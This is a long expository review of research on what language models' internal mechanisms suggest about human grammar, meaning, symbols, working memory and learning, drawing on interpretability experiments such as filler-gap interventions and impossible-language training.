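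Other studies are less direct. *Connecting concepts in the brain by mapping cortical representations of semantic relations* used brain recordings from people listening to natural speech and represented a relation, such as the one between "minute" and "day", as the difference between two word vectors from a computer model. It found that each relation involved a widespread network of brain areas. But if a model predicts brain activity as a weighted sum of a word vector's coordinates, its prediction for the difference between two word vectors will always be the difference between its predictions for the two words, so the model assumes the linearity that Serre and Pavlick want to test.

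*Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language* reports that activity in a human language area shares geometric patterns with a language model's activations. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* uses word vectors to study how the firing of 133 human neurons represents relationships among meanings. Both papers make the hypothesis more plausible, but a shared arrangement of words doesn't show that the brain gets from one word to another by adding a vector.

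A system can represent information without using it. Merullo and colleagues could test whether the model used the vector by inserting it, but nobody can currently do that as precisely in a person. Timing could serve as a substitute. If people use a similar mechanism to recall capitals, the brain activity pattern for the country should shift in roughly the same direction for Poland as for China just before they answer. The shift should be weaker or point elsewhere when they answer incorrectly.

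The network's vector arithmetic worked only for one-to-one relations, so it could find a country's capital but not its language. If brains use the same mechanism, brain patterns should show the same split. Finding that split would be better evidence for a shared mechanism than success with capitals alone. Even the simple word vectors of 2013 could compute Rome from Paris, France and Italy, so success with capitals might reflect only that brains and networks have learned about the same world.

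## What have the insides of language models shown about human language?

Linguists argued about grammar for decades before any machine could use it. Three of their disputes matter most for language models: whether children are born with knowledge specific to language, whether grammar depends on structure that isn't visible in word order, and whether words can have meaning for a system that has never perceived what they stand for.

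English questions illustrate the first two. A child who hears "The man is happy" and "Is the man happy?" could conclude that a question moves the first "is" to the front, or the "is" of the main clause. The two rules give different results only in longer sentences. From "The man who is tall is happy", the first rule produces "Is the man who tall is happy?" and the second produces "Is the man who is tall happy?" Children settle on the second rule, which depends on how words group into clauses. Noam Chomsky argued that they hear too little evidence to learn this from experience alone, so they must be born with a disposition towards rules of that kind. Linguists call this the argument from the *poverty of the stimulus*, and they call the inborn knowledge *universal grammar*. Chomsky founded the tradition known as *generative linguistics*.

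The third dispute is about *grounding*, the link between words and what people see, touch and do. Someone who knew no Chinese and had only a Chinese dictionary could learn how the words relate to one another, but might never learn what any of them refers to.

### Refuted, irrelevant or useful

Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, makes the strongest claim for the models. He argues that they learned grammar by predicting text, without the methods that some linguists considered essential, and that this undermines strong claims of innateness. He also regards a trained model as a genuine theory of language. To explain how, he imagines a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance (r) or with its square, and who fits one formula to the measurements:

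force = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r²

If the best fit has α near 0, the physicist has found that the second law is right. Similarly, training a language model searches a huge space of theories for the one that predicts text best. But α is easy to interpret, whereas a network has billions of weights, and Piantadosi accepts that finding out what they mean takes further research. The transformer that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly but produced nonsensical forces shows why that research is needed.

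Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, replies that, from similar experience, the models don't learn what people learn. English speakers can say "the book that Ann bought and that Bill read", but not "the book that Ann bought and that Bill read the paper". If one half leaves out the object, the other half has to leave it out too. In April 2023 GPT-4 preferred the faulty version of such a sentence, and four models that Katzir and his colleagues had tested earlier also failed. Katzir says his objection would stand even if a later model succeeded after training on more text, since children learn the rule from far less.

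Katzir adds that people can tell an unlikely sentence from an ungrammatical one, and that they can recover from their own mistakes. Someone who gets lost in "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" can work it out with more time. Generative linguists therefore distinguish *competence*, what a speaker knows, from *performance*, what the speaker manages on a given occasion. Katzir thinks language models lack this distinction.

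Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, argue mainly from the amount of data. They estimate that children hear at most ten million tokens a year, about ten times Trott's estimate. Even at that rate, a child would need 30,000 years to hear the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. They also argue that a scientific theory has to explain things, and that a model nobody can interpret doesn't, and they make the comparison with aeroplanes and birds.

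Futrell and Mahowald (2025) argue in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* that linguistic theory is still the best description of what speakers know, and that language models show how a very different kind of system can learn and represent the structures in that description. In their reply to more than twenty commentaries, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), they criticise the inference that a system trained on strings of words can only represent strings of words. People learn language from a stream of sound, and nobody concludes from this that they can only represent sounds.

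The camps are less uniform than they appear here. In *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, Chesi (2025) wants to reform generative linguistics rather than abandon it, but grants that the evidence against the poverty of the stimulus partly supports Piantadosi.

### Why outputs aren't enough

Rare words lower the probability a language model gives a sentence, so the simplest test of its grammar, whether it gives grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones, doesn't work. GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired", which uses rarer words, about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is therefore about 64 times as probable.

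Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is". Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2 gave the correct verb a higher probability for every plural subject and for 79% of singular ones, while people score 85% on this task. This partly answers Katzir, because a model can rank all sentences by probability and still have grammatical knowledge that careful comparisons reveal.

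A model can still pass such tests by using a shortcut. Kodner and colleagues warn that networks are notorious for exploiting accidental patterns in test sentences. Looking inside a model can help researchers decide whether it has learned the structure the test was meant to measure.

### A missing object

The verb "liked" normally needs an object, as in "The man liked him". In "I know who the man liked", nothing follows the verb, but the sentence is complete because the earlier word "who" serves as the object. Linguists call "who" the *filler* and the empty position after "liked" the *gap*. The two can be far apart, as in "I know who the nurse said that the man liked".

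English has many constructions with a filler and a gap. Clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked") and topicalisation ("Actually, the boy, the man liked") look different from questions, but many linguistic theories hold that all these constructions share one underlying structure. A model could instead have learned each construction separately, and its output might look the same.

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested this in Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. They built pairs of sentences that differ in whether there is a filler. After "I know who the man liked", the model should predict a full stop. After "I know that the man liked", it should predict something like "him". Then they used distributed alignment search, the method that looks for a variable in rotated activations,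 in its most restricted form, which changes the activations along only one direction:

new activations = base activations + (source reading − base reading) × direction

The base sentence has no filler and the source sentence has one. The intervention changes the base sentence's activations so that they extend as far along one direction as the source sentence's do. If the source's activations extend 3 units along the direction and the base's extend 1, the intervention adds 2 units of the direction to the base and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. Gradient descent finds the direction for which this change best makes the model continue the base sentence as if it had a filler.

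The score measures how far the intervention shifts the odds between the two continuations:

score = ln(P(him) ÷ P(full stop)) before + ln(P(full stop) ÷ P(him)) after

Suppose the intervention lowers the probability of "him" from 20% to 1% and raises that of the full stop from 2% to 30%. The score is ln 10 + ln 30, or about 5.7, which means the odds have shifted by a factor of 300.

The important test was transfer. Boguraev and colleagues learned a direction from six constructions and tried it on a seventh. They also varied whether the filler was a person ("who") or a thing ("what"), which makes no difference to the grammar in the usual theories. These are the average scores that follow from their statistical model of the results for the 1.4-billion-weight network, for interventions at the word "the" and at the verb:

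| Sentences tested | At "the" | At the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar construction, same kind of filler | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| New construction, same kind of filler | 2.5 | 10.8 |
| Familiar construction, other kind of filler | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| New construction, other kind of filler | 1.8 | 6.8 |

At the verb, a direction learned from other constructions worked almost as well on a new one. The difference was statistically significant in the middle-sized model, but not in this one or the largest. Switching between people and things had a much larger effect. It lowered the score for familiar constructions by about 4.5, which makes the shift in the odds almost ninety times smaller.

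The direction seems to represent more than "end the sentence here". It had a significantly smaller effect on pairs without a filler, such as "some man ran" and "that boy liked", where the first can end and the second needs an object. The effect was also smaller for agreement between subjects and verbs. In relative clauses such as "The boy who the man liked", the correct continuation is "was" rather than a full stop, so a direction for punctuation wouldn't have been enough.

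Transfer was stronger between some constructions than others. In a sample of 16,622 English sentences, Boguraev and colleagues counted 504 relative clauses of the relevant kind, 308 embedded questions, 82 direct questions, 20 clefts, and 6 examples each of pseudo-clefts ("Who the man liked was…") and topicalisation. Rare constructions tended to benefit from directions learned on common ones, perhaps because the model had too few examples to build a separate mechanism for them. Relative clauses and topicalisation didn't fit this pattern. The researchers attribute both exceptions to how little these constructions resemble the others. This is plausible, but they offered the explanation after seeing the results, and almost any trend based on six frequencies is fragile.

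Transfer from short sentences to longer ones was also uneven. In "who the nurse said that the man liked", a direction learned on one-clause sentences worked well as far as "nurse", became much weaker from "said" to the second "the", and recovered by "liked". The model reads from left to right, so it has no evidence of a second clause until "said".

### Who gains from the filler-gap result

These experiments are strong evidence that a model trained only on strings can represent something more abstract than strings, as Futrell and Mahowald maintain. They also support Piantadosi's claim that structure can emerge without anyone building it in. But they fit less well with his claim that the models refute generative linguistics, because linguists had proposed the common structure long before, and the researchers needed the concept of a filler and a gap to design the test.

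Katzir, as well as Kodner and colleagues, can reply that Pythia read far more text than any child hears, so the result is weak evidence about human learning. They can also point to the model's different handling of people and things as a sign that it hasn't learned the human rule. Boguraev and colleagues think the human rule may be less tidy than linguists assume. In experiments, people who have just heard a sentence structure are more likely to reuse it, and the effect is stronger when some of the words are the same. The model's sensitivity to words could be a flaw or a way it resembles people, and we can't tell which from experiments on models alone.

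Other evidence is less favourable to shared structure. Howitt and colleagues gave an older kind of network extra training examples of one filler-gap construction, and its performance on the others didn't improve. That network was much smaller and had a different design, so the two results don't contradict each other, but we can safely say only that some language models share a mechanism across constructions.

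### Languages that nobody speaks

If children are born with a preference for certain grammars, the world's languages should avoid the others. Katzir invents a word, "gleeb", for which "Gleeb boys smoke" would be true when there are more boys than smokers. No known language has a word like "every" or "most" with this meaning, even though the verb "outnumber" can express it. Linguists also know of no language whose grammar reverses the word order of a sentence from the fourth word on.

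Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn such *impossible languages* as easily as real ones, which would make them poor models of human learners. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They took about 100 million words of English from BabyLM, a competition to train models on amounts of text a child might hear, and made each language by altering every sentence in the same way, such as shuffling the words or reversing part of the sentence. They then trained five small GPT-2 models on each language, each from different starting weights.

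*Perplexity*, the measure used to compare the models, is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would do equally well on English and on any fixed, reversible rearrangement of it, because the probability of "red car" is the same whether you predict "red" or "car" first. A difference in perplexity between English and such a rearrangement therefore reflects the learner's biases. This doesn't hold for a random shuffle, which adds noise that no learner could predict.

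Perplexity stayed lower on English than on the impossible languages throughout training, which suggested that GPT-2 has learning biases somewhat like ours, although nobody built a universal grammar into it. But perplexity measures a model's output. When the researchers probed inside the models to see how they group words into phrases, they found minimal differences between the models trained on English and the others.

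Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the comparison in nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, with six impossible versions of each. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what you'd expect by chance (p = 0.892). Swapping neighbouring words made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, but full reversal and swapping the first and third words mostly made no difference or slightly helped. The real languages also differed more from one another than from their own impossible versions. Russian, Italian and all their impossible versions were harder to learn than every impossible version of the other seven languages.

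This is a serious challenge to the claim that GPT-2 generally prefers human languages. But counting wins hides their size, and many of the curves almost coincided. Judging by the total computing time, Ziv and colleagues seem to have trained only one model per dataset. They acknowledge that they cut text into tokens differently from Kallini's team and left out the gradual increase in step size at the start of training, and that such choices could reverse the results. They also point out that a preference that disappears when these settings change is a poor basis for a theory of human language.

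*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again found an advantage for natural language, with a final loss of 0.83 compared with 1.63 and 1.81 for two altered versions. It too used one training run per condition, so it adds little evidence for either side.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that even the favourable results count against the models. They attribute GPT-2's difficulty with some impossible languages to those languages being more complex or random, and point out that it learned several others easily. In their view, learning even one impossible language easily shows that a model doesn't learn as people do. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, add that Kallini's ranking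 of languages from less to more impossible is arbitrary, because nobody has specified what makes one more impossible than another.

Bowers and Mitchell's argument depends on people being unable to learn those languages, and there is little human evidence for that, partly because nobody can raise a child in reversed English. Researchers have found that adults' language areas become less active when they process impossible structures, which is suggestive, but adults already know a language. A pattern could also be absent from the world's languages for other reasons, such as history or the needs of communication, as Ziv and colleagues say. So the experiments have weakened one argument for language models as models of human learners, but have barely changed the case for or against universal grammar.

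### A child's share of text

Pythia's filler-gap mechanism came from web-scale training. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) looked for it in a GPT-2 model trained on BabyLM's 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child has heard by age 12. They used the same kind of intervention on copies of the model saved during training, and tested it on questions, which children hear constantly, and topicalisation, which they hardly ever hear.

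After 1 million tokens the score was about 0.8. The search therefore doesn't find a strong filler-gap direction in a barely trained network, which is a useful control for the earlier study. The score reached about 3 at 10 million tokens and passed 8 after around 50 million. At 100 million, a direction learned from questions scored 10.6 on questions and 6.2 on topicalisation, while one learned from topicalisation scored 7.8 on questions. Desai and Nair had predicted stronger transfer from the common construction to the rare one. They found the opposite, but the difference disappeared with further training.

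A model trained on an amount of text comparable to a child's language experience can therefore develop a partly shared mechanism, which is evidence against the view that this is impossible without inborn grammar. But the model learned more slowly than children do. Toddlers are sensitive to fillers and gaps at about 18 months, and children have robust knowledge of them between the ages of three and five. BabyLM's organisers equate 10 million tokens with the experience of a child aged two to five, and the model's mechanism was still weak after that much training. Desai and Nair conclude that models of language learning need biases specific to language.

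Their data support a weaker conclusion, that this model needs more text than a child. The model might lack a language-specific bias, or it might just be an inefficient learner of everything. A copy saved after 10 million tokens has also read that text only once, and might learn more from reading it many times. Unlike the model, children also hear speech, see what people are talking about and get answers when they speak. Katzir anticipated this last point and accepts that such experience could help with knowledge of the world, but he sees no reason it would teach a child the rule about leaving out objects on both sides of "and".

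Kodner and colleagues address the same issue with results from computational learning theory, which show that no method can learn every computable pattern from a feasible amount of data and computing time. A learner that succeeds on little data must rule out most patterns in advance. So Piantadosi is wrong if he means that an unconstrained learner could do what children do. Language models also start out favoring some patterns over others. In one experiment that Kodner and colleagues cite, the training examples fitted both a word-order rule and a hierarchical rule. Transformers apparently learned the hierarchical rule, while another kind of network learned the word-order rule.

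The theorems don't require the constraints to be about language. Piantadosi suggests building other principles or limits into small models, and Kodner and colleagues ask what these would be if not some form of universal grammar. If every bias counts as universal grammar, everyone already agrees that it exists. The disagreement is whether children need biases that are useful only for language.

The question rule from the beginning of this section gives some evidence that general ones can achieve a lot. Futrell and Mahowald cite experiments in which recurrent networks, trained to turn statements into questions, learned to move the first "is". Ahuja and colleagues later used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, which contains nothing about clauses, and their models learned the structural rule. But Katzir cites work by Yedetore and colleagues in which models trained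 on amounts of text similar to children's input failed to learn the rule. The amount and kind of text, the design of the network and the training objective all seem to matter, and nobody has yet separated their effects well enough to say which ones resemble those in a child's learning.

### Colour words without colours

Piantadosi argues that text alone might teach a model about more than text. He describes writing as a low-dimensional projection of thought, like a shadow that has fewer dimensions than the object casting it. Mathematicians have shown that you can sometimes recover the full state of a moving system from one measurement repeated over time. For example, you can work out which way a pendulum is swinging from two positions measured in quick succession, though not from one. Piantadosi thinks it plausible that a good enough learner could recover parts of human thought from text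 in a similar way. This is only an analogy, because text, unlike measurements of a pendulum, depends on what the writer chooses to mention.

Three findings from earlier sections partly fit this idea. The language model that Pavlick's group tested could apply the relations between colours to rotated colour codes. Probes can read some information about places' locations from language models' activations. By some measures, language models also become more like image models as they improve.

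All three results are about relations between colours, between places, or between the patterns in two networks. They count against the view that text contains no usable information about the perceived world, but they don't show that "red" refers to anything for the model. In the colour experiment, the model still needed examples that tied some colour words to codes. One reasonable reading is that text supplies the structure and a few links to the world could fix what the words stand for. Someone who thinks that meaning requires perception can accept the experiment and still reply that a code for red isn't the colour red.

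The text also came from people who could see. A model that learns about colour from their descriptions shows that one learner can manage without sight if many others had it. It doesn't show that a community without perception could have developed a meaningful language. Because these studies mostly use probes or outputs, they don't show whether a model uses its map of places or colours when it writes an ordinary sentence about them.

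### Grammar and the rest of thought

People often treat fluent language as a sign of intelligence, and clumsy reasoning as a sign that a model doesn't really have language. Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, consider both inferences fallacies. They distinguish *formal linguistic competence*, which is getting the form of a language right, from *functional linguistic competence*, which is using language to do things in the world. Knowing that "The dogs in my bedroom is asleep" is wrong takes formal competence. Working out whether the dogs will wake up if you vacuum takes functional competence, which draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world and an understanding of other people. (This is a different use of "competence" from Chomsky's.)

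The distinction comes from studies of the brain. A network of areas, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences. It doesn't respond the same way when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, listen to music or read computer code. Evidence from brain damage also supports the distinction, because some people with global aphasia have lost nearly all their language but can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and handle complicated social situations.

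Mahowald and colleagues judged in 2024 that language models had near-human formal competence in English and patchy functional competence. Their assessment of functional competence is now the more outdated of the two, because models have since become much better at reasoning. Formal competence matters more for linguistics. If grammar and reasoning are separable, a model's mistakes in logic don't disqualify it as evidence about grammar. This supports Futrell and Mahowald's position, but it doesn't answer Katzir's objections, since his main examples are failures of linguistic form.

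A model's outputs can't show whether it keeps syntax and meaning apart internally. Piantadosi points out that transformers represent both in the same vectors and have no components designated for either. The filler-gap direction is consistent with this, because it worked less well when the filler changed from a person to a thing.

There is also evidence that some parts of a model specialise in particular kinds of grammar. Arora, Wu and colleagues could control subject-verb agreement with about a hundred neurons. Kryvosheieva and colleagues, cited by Desai and Nair, report that a model uses the same units for different kinds of agreement. The filler-gap direction had much less effect on agreement than on other filler-gap sentences, so the two seem to rely on partly different mechanisms.

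These are all divisions within grammar. To find a counterpart to the brain's language network, researchers would have to identify units that respond to many kinds of sentences, disable them, and show that the model gets worse at grammar but not at arithmetic. They would also need to find other units whose loss impairs arithmetic but not grammar. Otherwise, arithmetic might be unaffected only because it was easier or because other parts of the network compensated. The prompts would also have to be chosen carefully, since solving an arithmetic problem written in words requires understanding language.

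Mahowald and colleagues suggest that models may need separate mechanisms for form and function before they can use language as people do. Engineers could build in this separation, or it could emerge in training. If it emerged in training, that would suggest that the brain's separation has something to do with the task of using language. If models came to use language as well as people without any such separation, the explanation for ours would more likely lie in how brains evolve and develop.

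## What have network mechanisms suggested about symbols, memory and learning?

Pythia's filler-gap direction works a little like a variable in a computer program, because it marks an open slot that many words could fill. Cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether human thought uses such slots. In *symbolic* theories, the mind stores separate symbols and combines them by rules. In *connectionist* theories, the mind is a network of simple units that learns by changing the strengths of its connections, and it may contain no symbols or rules.

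### John loves Mary

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known case for symbols in 1988. They pointed out that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and called this *systematicity*. Symbolic theories explain it easily. Both thoughts consist of the same three symbols in different places, so whatever builds one can build the other. This explanation relies on *compositionality*, the principle that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are arranged.

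They argued that networks give us no reason to expect systematicity. A designer could include a unit for "John loves Mary" and leave out one for "Mary loves John". Separate units for John, loving and Mary wouldn't help, because both thoughts would switch on the same three. Adding structure could keep the thoughts apart, but then the network would merely be hardware for a symbolic system. They concluded that either networks can't explain systematicity, or they explain the mind only at Marr's implementation level.

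Paul Smolensky replied with a method called the *tensor product*. Each person is a vector and so is each role. The network multiplies every number in the person's vector by every number in the role's vector, then adds up the results for all the people in the thought. Suppose John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the role of lover is (0.6, 0.8) and the role of loved one is (0.8, −0.6). Two people in two roles then give four activations:

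| Thought | Activations |
|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 3, −1, 2, 1 |
| Mary loves John | 2.6, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4 |

To identify the lover in the first thought, the network multiplies each pair of activations by the lover vector and adds the products. The first pair gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, the second gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and (1, 2) is the vector for John. The network can recover John even though all four activations depend on both people and no single unit stands for him. In Smolensky's view, symbols and rules describe such a system approximately, and the exact laws are about activations.

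Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that this shows only that a network can be systematic, while a theory of the mind has to explain why people always are. That was a strong objection to networks whose designers picked the representations. With trained networks, researchers can find out which representations training produces, and under what conditions. Ellie Pavlick has argued that today's networks therefore need not conflict with symbolic theories. A network may learn to run something like a symbolic algorithm, and researchers have to look inside it to find out whether it does.

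### Variables in attention heads

The syllables *ga ti ga* follow the pattern ABA, and *ga ti ti* follows ABB. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants can learn such a pattern and recognise it in new syllables. The finding has been a standard argument for symbols ever since, because infants can't recognise the pattern in new syllables just by remembering the ones they heard.

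Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the task to Llama3-70B. They used random English tokens and showed it two complete examples, followed by a third without its last word. The model completed the pattern correctly 95% of the time. They think it does so in three steps, each carried out by a different group of attention heads:

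1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* match the third word of each example with the first or the second. They pass on the position of the match, mostly without the word itself, which amounts to labelling the third word A or B.
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use these labels to predict the label of the missing word. They do for labels roughly what induction heads do for tokens.
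3. In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the word with that label in the unfinished example and copy it.

The main evidence comes from activation patching. Here are two prompts, shortened to one example each:

- *cat dog cat, pen cup* (ABA, so the answer is "pen")
- *dog cat cat, cup pen* (ABB, so the answer is also "pen")

The third word is "cat" in both prompts, but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. If the heads carry the label, copying their output from the second prompt into the first should make the model apply ABB to "pen cup" and answer "cup". Neither prompt has "cup" as its answer, so copying a word or an answer couldn't produce it. Copying the heads' output shifted the model's scores toward "cup". Removing the most important heads of any one group quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, while removing unimportant heads from the same layers did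 so only when almost none were left.

The heads in the second group are largely the same ones that produce function vectors, such as the vector that made GPT-J recommend Rome instead of Florence. The two scores had a correlation of 0.82 across heads. So a vector that seemed to mean "do this task" may, at least here, be a prediction about a variable.

The labels aren't perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups retain some information about the particular words. The task also has only two patterns, so "this word is an A", "the rule is ABA" and "copy the first word" all make the same predictions, and the patches can't show which of these the heads represent. A system of symbols should be able to use the same variable in many patterns.

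### How much variety do variables need?

Attention compares tokens with each other, so transformers might learn variables because their design makes it easy. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested this by training networks from scratch on the same kind of pattern. To look for a variable, they averaged the activations at the third word over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts, and swapped the averages in new prompts:

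new activations = old activations − ABA average + ABB average

The *flip rate* is the share of prompts for which the network then gives the answer that the other rule requires.

The flip rate depended heavily on the variety of the training data. It was near 0% with 200 different training prompts and 100% with 100,000. It was 5% for networks trained on a vocabulary of 100 tokens and close to 100% for vocabularies of 500 or more. Yet the 100-token networks solved new problems without the variable. Training them on ten rules instead of two raised the flip rate to 95%. Training them on two rules for much longer also raised it sharply, long after they had learned to give the right answers.

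The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of attention that might help with variables, and flip rates stayed at about 90% or more. A plain feed-forward network with no attention reached 100% in all five runs. They found the same on a second task, completing lists like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" with "tall". This task is close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, since the network has to keep track of which description belongs to whom.

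These small networks reproduced only the first of Llama's three groups of heads. They applied the rule differently, by rotating the activations so that the right word ended up where the output weights could read it. Nobody has yet worked out what the plain network does.

The variables found in Llama fit an old theory in psychology. Fodor and Pylyshyn always allowed that a neural network could implement symbols, and they could say that Llama's attention heads do so. The result counts against the claim that a learner needs built-in symbols, though Llama learned from a huge amount of text written by people who may have had them. The hypothesis that variables come from variety in the training data is new.

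An experiment could train people on invented syllables, some appearing only as A and others only as B, and then test them with the roles reversed. Li and Webb's networks failed this test when they had trained on 100 tokens with fully fixed roles, but passed it with a large vocabulary. If people learn variables in the same way, those who trained on a few syllables should do much worse than those who trained on many. If they have variables from the start, the number of syllables should matter little. Infants would be the best participants, because adults have already had a lifetime of varied patterns.

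### Gates in working memory

A variable is useful only if a system can put something in it, keep it there and get it back. People do this with *working memory*, which holds a few items for seconds at a time. One theory is that working memory relies on *gating*. In this theory, groups of neurons in the prefrontal cortex each hold an item, and the basal ganglia, deeper in the brain, control two kinds of gate. An input gate determines whether a new item is stored and where, and an output gate determines which stored item affects what the person does next. The loops between the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia are called *frontostriatal circuits*.

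Transformers have no such gates, but Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, thought that attention might learn to act like them. They adapted a task that psychologists use to study gating. It has two memory registers, and at each step the network has to report whether a symbol matches the one in a given register. It must then either store the new symbol there or ignore it:

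| Instruction | Register | New symbol | Symbol already held | Correct answer | Symbol held afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 0 | 5 | 4 | Different | 5 |
| Store | 1 | 3 | 3 | Same | 3 |
| Ignore | 1 | 4 | 3 | Different | 3 |
| Ignore | 0 | 5 | 5 | Same | 5 |

Always answering "different" would be right about 66% of the time, and the best shortcut tested reached 80%. After training, a tiny transformer with two layers and two attention heads per layer made no mistakes on the test sequences.

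In this network, the keys acted as input gates. Its second layer gave steps marked "ignore" only 0.4% of its attention on average. If the first instruction in the table were changed to "ignore", the last answer would be "different", because register 0 would still hold a 4. When the researchers copied only the keys from a sequence with a change like this, attention moved away from the changed step in every test case. The queries acted as output gates. Changing the register in the query alone made the network look up the symbol in the other register.

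They then trained 20 more networks with different starting weights. Five were perfect, and three of those five quickly learned to pass both patching tests. The other 15 answered between 94% and 99.99% of the questions correctly, but many failed the patching tests, with scores as low as 49%. So gating is correlated with better performance, but networks can do the task almost perfectly without it. The correlation is also quite uncertain because only five networks were perfect.

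I would call this an old theory rediscovered under favourable conditions, because gating theorists designed the original task to require gates, and a transformer's keys and queries already separate storing from reading. The resemblance is weakest at the input gate. In people, a closed gate is supposed to protect working memory from a new item, whereas a transformer keeps every token in its context and gives little attention to the ones it ignores. Transformers also have no fixed limit on how many items they hold, although later work cited by Russin, Pavlick and Frank reports that they can behave as if they had one.

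This difference suggests an experiment in which people do the register task and are occasionally shown a symbol they had just been told to ignore for that register. If the input gate kept the symbol out, they should reject it as quickly as any other symbol they have seen recently. If they took it in and have to filter it out when they answer, they should be slower and sometimes wrongly say "same". The comparison symbols need to be equally recent and come from the other register, since people might hesitate over anything familiar.

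### Practice in blocks and mixed practice

Whether people learn better by practising one kind of problem at a time or by mixing several kinds depends on the task. In a study of category learning by Noh and colleagues, practising one category at a time helped when a simple rule separated the categories, such as "short lines are A", while mixing them helped when the category depended on a combination of length and angle that is hard to put into words. The usual explanation is that people have two learning systems, one that looks for rules and one that slowly builds up associations.

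*Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) proposed that a single network could do both, because it can learn in context as well as by changing its weights. The weights change a lot only when the network fails to get the answers right from context, because otherwise the loss is small.

They first trained a transformer on 12,000 category tasks, so that it learned how to learn a new one from 32 examples. Then they gave it tasks it hadn't seen. "Rotated" means that the category depends on both features:

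| Task | How the network learned | Blocked | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | From context | 99.1% | 88.9% |
| Rotated | From context | 70.9% | 62.8% |
| Rotated | After changing its weights | 61.8% | 100% |

Blocked practice lowers accuracy in the last row because of *catastrophic forgetting*. While the network practises category B, the changes to its weights overwrite what it learned about category A. Mixed practice prevents this because every stretch of training includes both categories. The test in the last row is somewhat easier than the other two because it uses the practised examples rather than new ones.

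A second task tests compositionality. Each coloured animal has a place on a grid, with its colour giving one coordinate and its species the other. The learner sees 9 of the 25 combinations and has to place the rest, for example by working out where a blue alligator goes from where other blue animals and other alligators go. Networks without the earlier training on many tasks learned the 9 examples but couldn't place new combinations. Networks that had this training placed 100% of the new combinations correctly from context when the examples were blocked, and 23.3% when they were mixed. People also do better at this task when the examples are blocked.

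The blocking advantage is less spontaneous than it sounds, because all 12,000 training tasks had simple rules and blocked examples. When Russin and colleagues trained a network on rotated versions of the animal task instead, the pattern reversed, and blocking helped with rotated tasks. Language models provide better evidence, because nobody had trained them for this. Llama 2 placed 94% of new combinations correctly after blocked examples and 83% after mixed ones. GPT-3.5 showed a similar difference (96% against 79%), but it was tested on far fewer trials, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Even in language models, the advantage may come from the text they were trained on, since people usually write about one thing at a time.

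The effects are also much smaller in people. The journal version, *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (2025), reports human advantages of 0.47 standard deviations for blocking and 0.33 for mixing. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the better group would outscore a random person from the other group about 63% of the time for blocking and 59% for mixing. People don't forget the first category whenever they learn a second, so forgetting can be only part of the explanation.

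The journal version adds a trade-off between flexibility and retention. Solving a problem easily from context produces few errors, so little goes into long-term memory. Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025) reports that people also remember a task better when it was harder to get right.

### Do people learn like transformers?

Few studies of this kind put people and networks through the same training. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) trained 530 people and transformer networks on the same task. Participants saw a ring of pictures and digits, with one more picture in the middle. The correct digit was always three steps clockwise from the picture in the ring that matched the middle one. Nobody told participants this rule, so they could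 either discover it or memorise a digit for each picture.

The researchers varied how often each picture appeared:

frequency of a picture ∝ 1 ÷ (its rank)^α

The parameter α sets how unevenly often the training pictures appear. With α = 0, all pictures are equally common. With α = 4, the most common picture appears on about 92% of trials, 16 times as often as the second. People trained with α = 0 got 86% right on new pictures, which requires the rule, but only 7% on a memory test, where guessing gives about 10%. People trained with α = 4 got 17% right on new pictures and 97% on the memory test. Transformers switched from the rule to memory in much the same way, at about the same α. A preregistered repeat of the experiment with new participants gave the same result.

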